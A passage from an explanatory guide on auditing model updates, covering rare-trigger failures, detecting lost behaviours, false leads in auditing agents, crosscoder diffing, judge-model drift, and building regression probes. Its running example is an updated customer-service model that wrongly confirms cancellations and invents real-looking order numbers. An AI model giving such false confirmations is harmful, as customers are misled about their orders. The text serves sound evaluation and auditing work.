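Customers send far more prompts than any tester does. At a million requests a day, a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 requests occurs 100 times daily. But if one affected customer in 50 complains, the company gets only two complaints a day about the cancellations, among all its other complaints. The complaints also arrive after the harm, perhaps days later, when the customer receives an order that the model had wrongly confirmed as cancelled.

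The number of complaints is also a poor estimate of how often a failure occurs, because people report failures they can see, such as a refusal, and seldom report an invented order number that looks real. They may even like the change, as many users seemed to with the GPT-4o update. Still, a single detailed complaint can provide the hint that a search needs.

Logs can reveal a loss that customers haven't noticed. For each kind of request, the company can compare how often customers repeated themselves, corrected the model or asked for a person before and after the update. The customers and their requests may have changed too, so a difference in the logs is only a reason to look closer. Before release, the company can make a cleaner comparison by removing personal details from old requests and running both versions of the model on them. This works best for single requests, because the customer's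 later messages in a logged conversation respond to the old model's replies and might have been different with the new one.

### Why an absent behaviour is harder to notice

Nearly all these experiments planted a new behaviour in the model. A new behaviour often also appears in responses to unrelated prompts, as the personas and the chocolate did, but a lost behaviour can be noticed only on prompts that should have produced it.

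The closest test of whether a comparison can find a lost behaviour is Pope and colleagues' comparison of a Llama model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences from prompts about personality and values survived checking, and on average fewer than one of 15 did from prompts about common misconceptions. Ten of the 50 from prompts about people and other named subjects survived, with an average AUC of only 0.59. The main themes were blank, wrong or vague answers, which were side effects of the training, and did not include the loss of knowledge about the novels. The comparison might have found that loss with prompts about Harry Potter, but a tester would have needed to know to include them.

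A lost behaviour can also look like an improvement. A model comparing answers about shipped orders may report that the updated model "confirms requests more directly", and nobody will see a problem unless they check the shipping data. An agent that queries only the updated model has even less evidence of the loss, because a polite confirmation is not suspicious in itself.

To make absences easier to find, the company can ask a language model to describe what the baseline regularly does, including its warnings, questions and refusals, across many kinds of request. It can then check whether the updated model still does each of these things. Searches for increases can also be reversed. Kocher and colleagues' method ranks only tokens that became more likely, but swapping the two models would rank those that became less likely. Even then, a search over random web texts could miss a drop in the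 probability of "shipped" that occurs only in conversations about cancellations, which those texts hardly ever contain.

### False alarms and the judge model

Every search produces false leads. The agent in AuditBench submits ten guesses per run, so a developer would have to check about 17 guesses for each successful run, even with the most successful tool. Some tools made the agent less successful by misleading it. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones.

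Internal comparisons have the same problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set aside part of the dictionary for each model's own features. In an artificial test with known answers, this recovered more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking one that turns out to be false. That holds as long as someone has time to check the reported differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that features that seem unique to one model can arise partly from how the dictionary was trained.

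As with a single probe, comparing two runs of the baseline on different servers is a useful control. Any difference that survives checking is a false alarm, and the number of false alarms shows how many to expect from a real comparison.

The results also depend on the model that proposes or judges the differences. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. A more complex procedure with a multi-step rubric made such errors more common for nearly all model families. If the company changes its judge between two searches, it may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model. It should have the same judge assess the answers from both versions of its model,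 and have people check any finding that could affect a release.

### Turning a finding into a permanent probe

Suppose an agent reports that the updated model no longer warns customers about shipped orders. The company first writes 20 new, differently worded requests that fit this description and runs both versions on them. The baseline gives the warning in 19 cases and the updated model in 2, with 17 items lost and none gained. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.000015, which would be significant even after correcting for 1,000 proposed differences.

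The company next tests how far the loss extends by changing one condition at a time, trying returns instead of cancellations, orders that are packed but not yet shipped, and other languages. If the model has also stopped warning about non-refundable tickets, the probe should cover warnings about actions that cannot be undone, with a separate score for each kind. The company must also decide whether the change is harmful, which is easy here but would not be if the model had only stopped apologising.

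The requests that led to the discovery can go into the probe's practice portion. The release portion needs new items, including near cases such as, in this example, orders that have not shipped. The company then measures the baseline on these new items and sets a limit.

The company also runs the new probe on saved copies of earlier versions to find out which update caused the loss. Hossain and colleagues stored four classifier versions' answers to one fixed test set, which makes it possible to compare any two versions later. But stored answers don't cover the items in a new probe, so the company needs the old models themselves.

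A search that finds nothing belongs in the release report too, with the number and kinds of prompts it covered. If a search of 5,000 random prompts finds no loss, and would have detected any that occurred, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one ordinary prompt in 1,700 triggers a loss. The search could still miss a loss affecting the cancellations, which are only one in 10,000 prompts.
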